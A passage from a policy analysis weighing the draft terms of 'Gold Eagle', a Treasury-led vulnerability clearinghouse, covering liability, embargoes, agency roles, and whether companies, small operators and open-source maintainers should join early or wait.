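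Companies should try to change the clause on national security before accepting it for Gold Eagle. The draft's limits on sharing do not restrict law enforcement, counterintelligence or "other activities in the interest of national security". Read literally, the clause could let an intelligence agency use an unpatched flaw against a foreign target. While the 2015 Act is in force, its limits on government use would still apply to submissions it covers. A company could also ask for a specific promise that nobody will use its submissions for offensive operations.

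The draft also gives companies little recourse if officials break their promises. Its only remedy is to end the agreement, although each side keeps any rights it has under other laws. If an official carelessly released a bank's exploit, the bank could leave the programme but couldn't claim damages under the agreement. The two sides agree to hold each other harmless for information they provide in good faith, but customers and other outsiders could still sue. The government doesn't guarantee that its information is accurate or effective, so a utility that followed bad advice from the programme would bear the cost.

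The draft has no rule on how long to keep a flaw secret or when a maker may warn its customers, because the programme dealt with contractors' own systems. About 80 percent of reports to the department's existing disclosure programme involved problems other than software flaws, such as incorrect settings, which the system's owner can usually fix alone. Yarbrough and Tyzenhaus put the typical embargo for software flaws at 90 to 120 days, since makers need time to write a patch. Gold Eagle deals mainly with software flaws, so its terms would need an embargo rule from another source, such as CERT/CC's policy.

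Yarbrough and Tyzenhaus also worried about the number of reports. They thought the pilot could handle two or three a week for each company, but would need more money and staff if that rose to 30 to 50. AI tools could easily produce that many, so a company that accepts fixed deadlines should ask for a limit on how many reports it has to deal with at once.

They also suggested rewarding participants, for example by letting contractors show government inspectors the flaws they had fixed. Bank examiners could similarly give banks credit for joining Gold Eagle, but staying out would then begin to count against a bank, and participation would become less voluntary.

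### Whether the Treasury should lead

Some experts question the need for a new clearinghouse. Alex Stamos of Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here", because the private sector was doing a great job. He has also called for restaffing CISA, so he may mean that private groups can handle most of the work and a restaffed CISA can do the rest without a new clearinghouse. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, likewise saw no clear reason to create a separate body instead of giving existing ones more resources.

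The practical argument against this is that CISA was weak when Trump signed the order. The administration had cut its staff by a third and proposed reducing its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In May, Michael Daniel said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI and cyber threats (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026)). Giving the Treasury the lead avoided that problem without solving it, and CISA still has to handle the disclosure cases.

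CISA's position has since improved in one respect, as it was preparing in September to hire about 250 people. But officials have left it out of public discussions of a new White House task force on AI. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A company that discusses Gold Eagle only with CISA may therefore miss some of the decision-makers.

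Moussouris also objects that coordinating vulnerabilities isn't part of the Treasury's mission. Her point about trust matters most for open-source maintainers and independent researchers, most of whom have never dealt with the Treasury. Banks already know it well, but some may hesitate to report their software flaws to it because the supervisor of national banks is part of the department.

Companies are unlikely to get the Treasury replaced, because Trump's order gives it the job by name. They have a better chance of persuading officials to let CISA receive every submission. The Treasury would stay in charge, finders would report to an agency they know, and companies would have a safer claim to immunity.

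Companies could also ask for evidence that the clearinghouse works. Moussouris wants a public baseline that compares how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs return, before and after Gold Eagle's launch. The programme has been running since July, so officials would have to reconstruct the earlier figures from existing records and keep publishing new ones. Moussouris noted that Anthropic had not updated the count of fixed bugs on its dashboard since 22 May.

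### Joining early or waiting

A company that joins early may help decide rules that later participants have to accept. Its engineers could show officials where a proposed deadline or form would fail, and it might also receive useful warnings sooner. The companies that helped build Gold Eagle have already had a chance to influence the rules, but it isn't known whether they asked for particular terms or got them.

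The case for waiting is that officials will still know what a company submitted even if it later leaves the programme. A company that submits now has no published promise about who will read its report, and it may lose the 2015 Act's protection for anything it sends after 11 December. It would also lose fairly little by waiting, because it could still report flaws through VINCE-NT and tell the software's maker. It would mainly give up a chance to shape the terms, and perhaps some early warnings.

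A large bank or AI developer would probably do best to negotiate the terms before joining. It could send the Treasury and CISA a marked-up version of the SEI draft now and withhold its scanning plans and exploits until it gets an answer. But if every company waited for someone else to negotiate, officials would write the terms with little idea of what companies need.

Small operators have less reason to hurry. A rural hospital that mainly wants warnings should confirm its contact at CISA, as Charfoos and colleagues suggest. It shouldn't promise to install patches by a deadline in exchange for information that CISA might send it anyway.

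Small operators risk having larger companies settle the terms without them. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that in November CISA had identified about 100 vital infrastructure companies for targeted talks about security. The talks are about strengthening the companies' systems, not about Gold Eagle, but they give the companies regular access to officials that a small water utility doesn't have. ANCHOR-CI may not correct this, because its exemption removes the requirement for balanced membership. Murray also warns that many organisations won't have the time or money to join every council that affects them.

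Large companies could accept terms that others could not meet. A bank with hundreds of security engineers might agree to patch serious flaws within three days because it already does so, and officials might then offer everyone the same agreement. Publishing the agreement before anyone signs it would give smaller companies a chance to object. Trade associations could negotiate for small utilities, and groups such as the Linux Foundation for open-source projects.

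Volunteer maintainers need separate terms, with no fixed deadlines and the right to turn down reports they can't handle. Under a rule like the one in SEI's draft, officials could remove a maintainer who missed a deadline, and the programme would lose contact with the person best able to fix the flaw.
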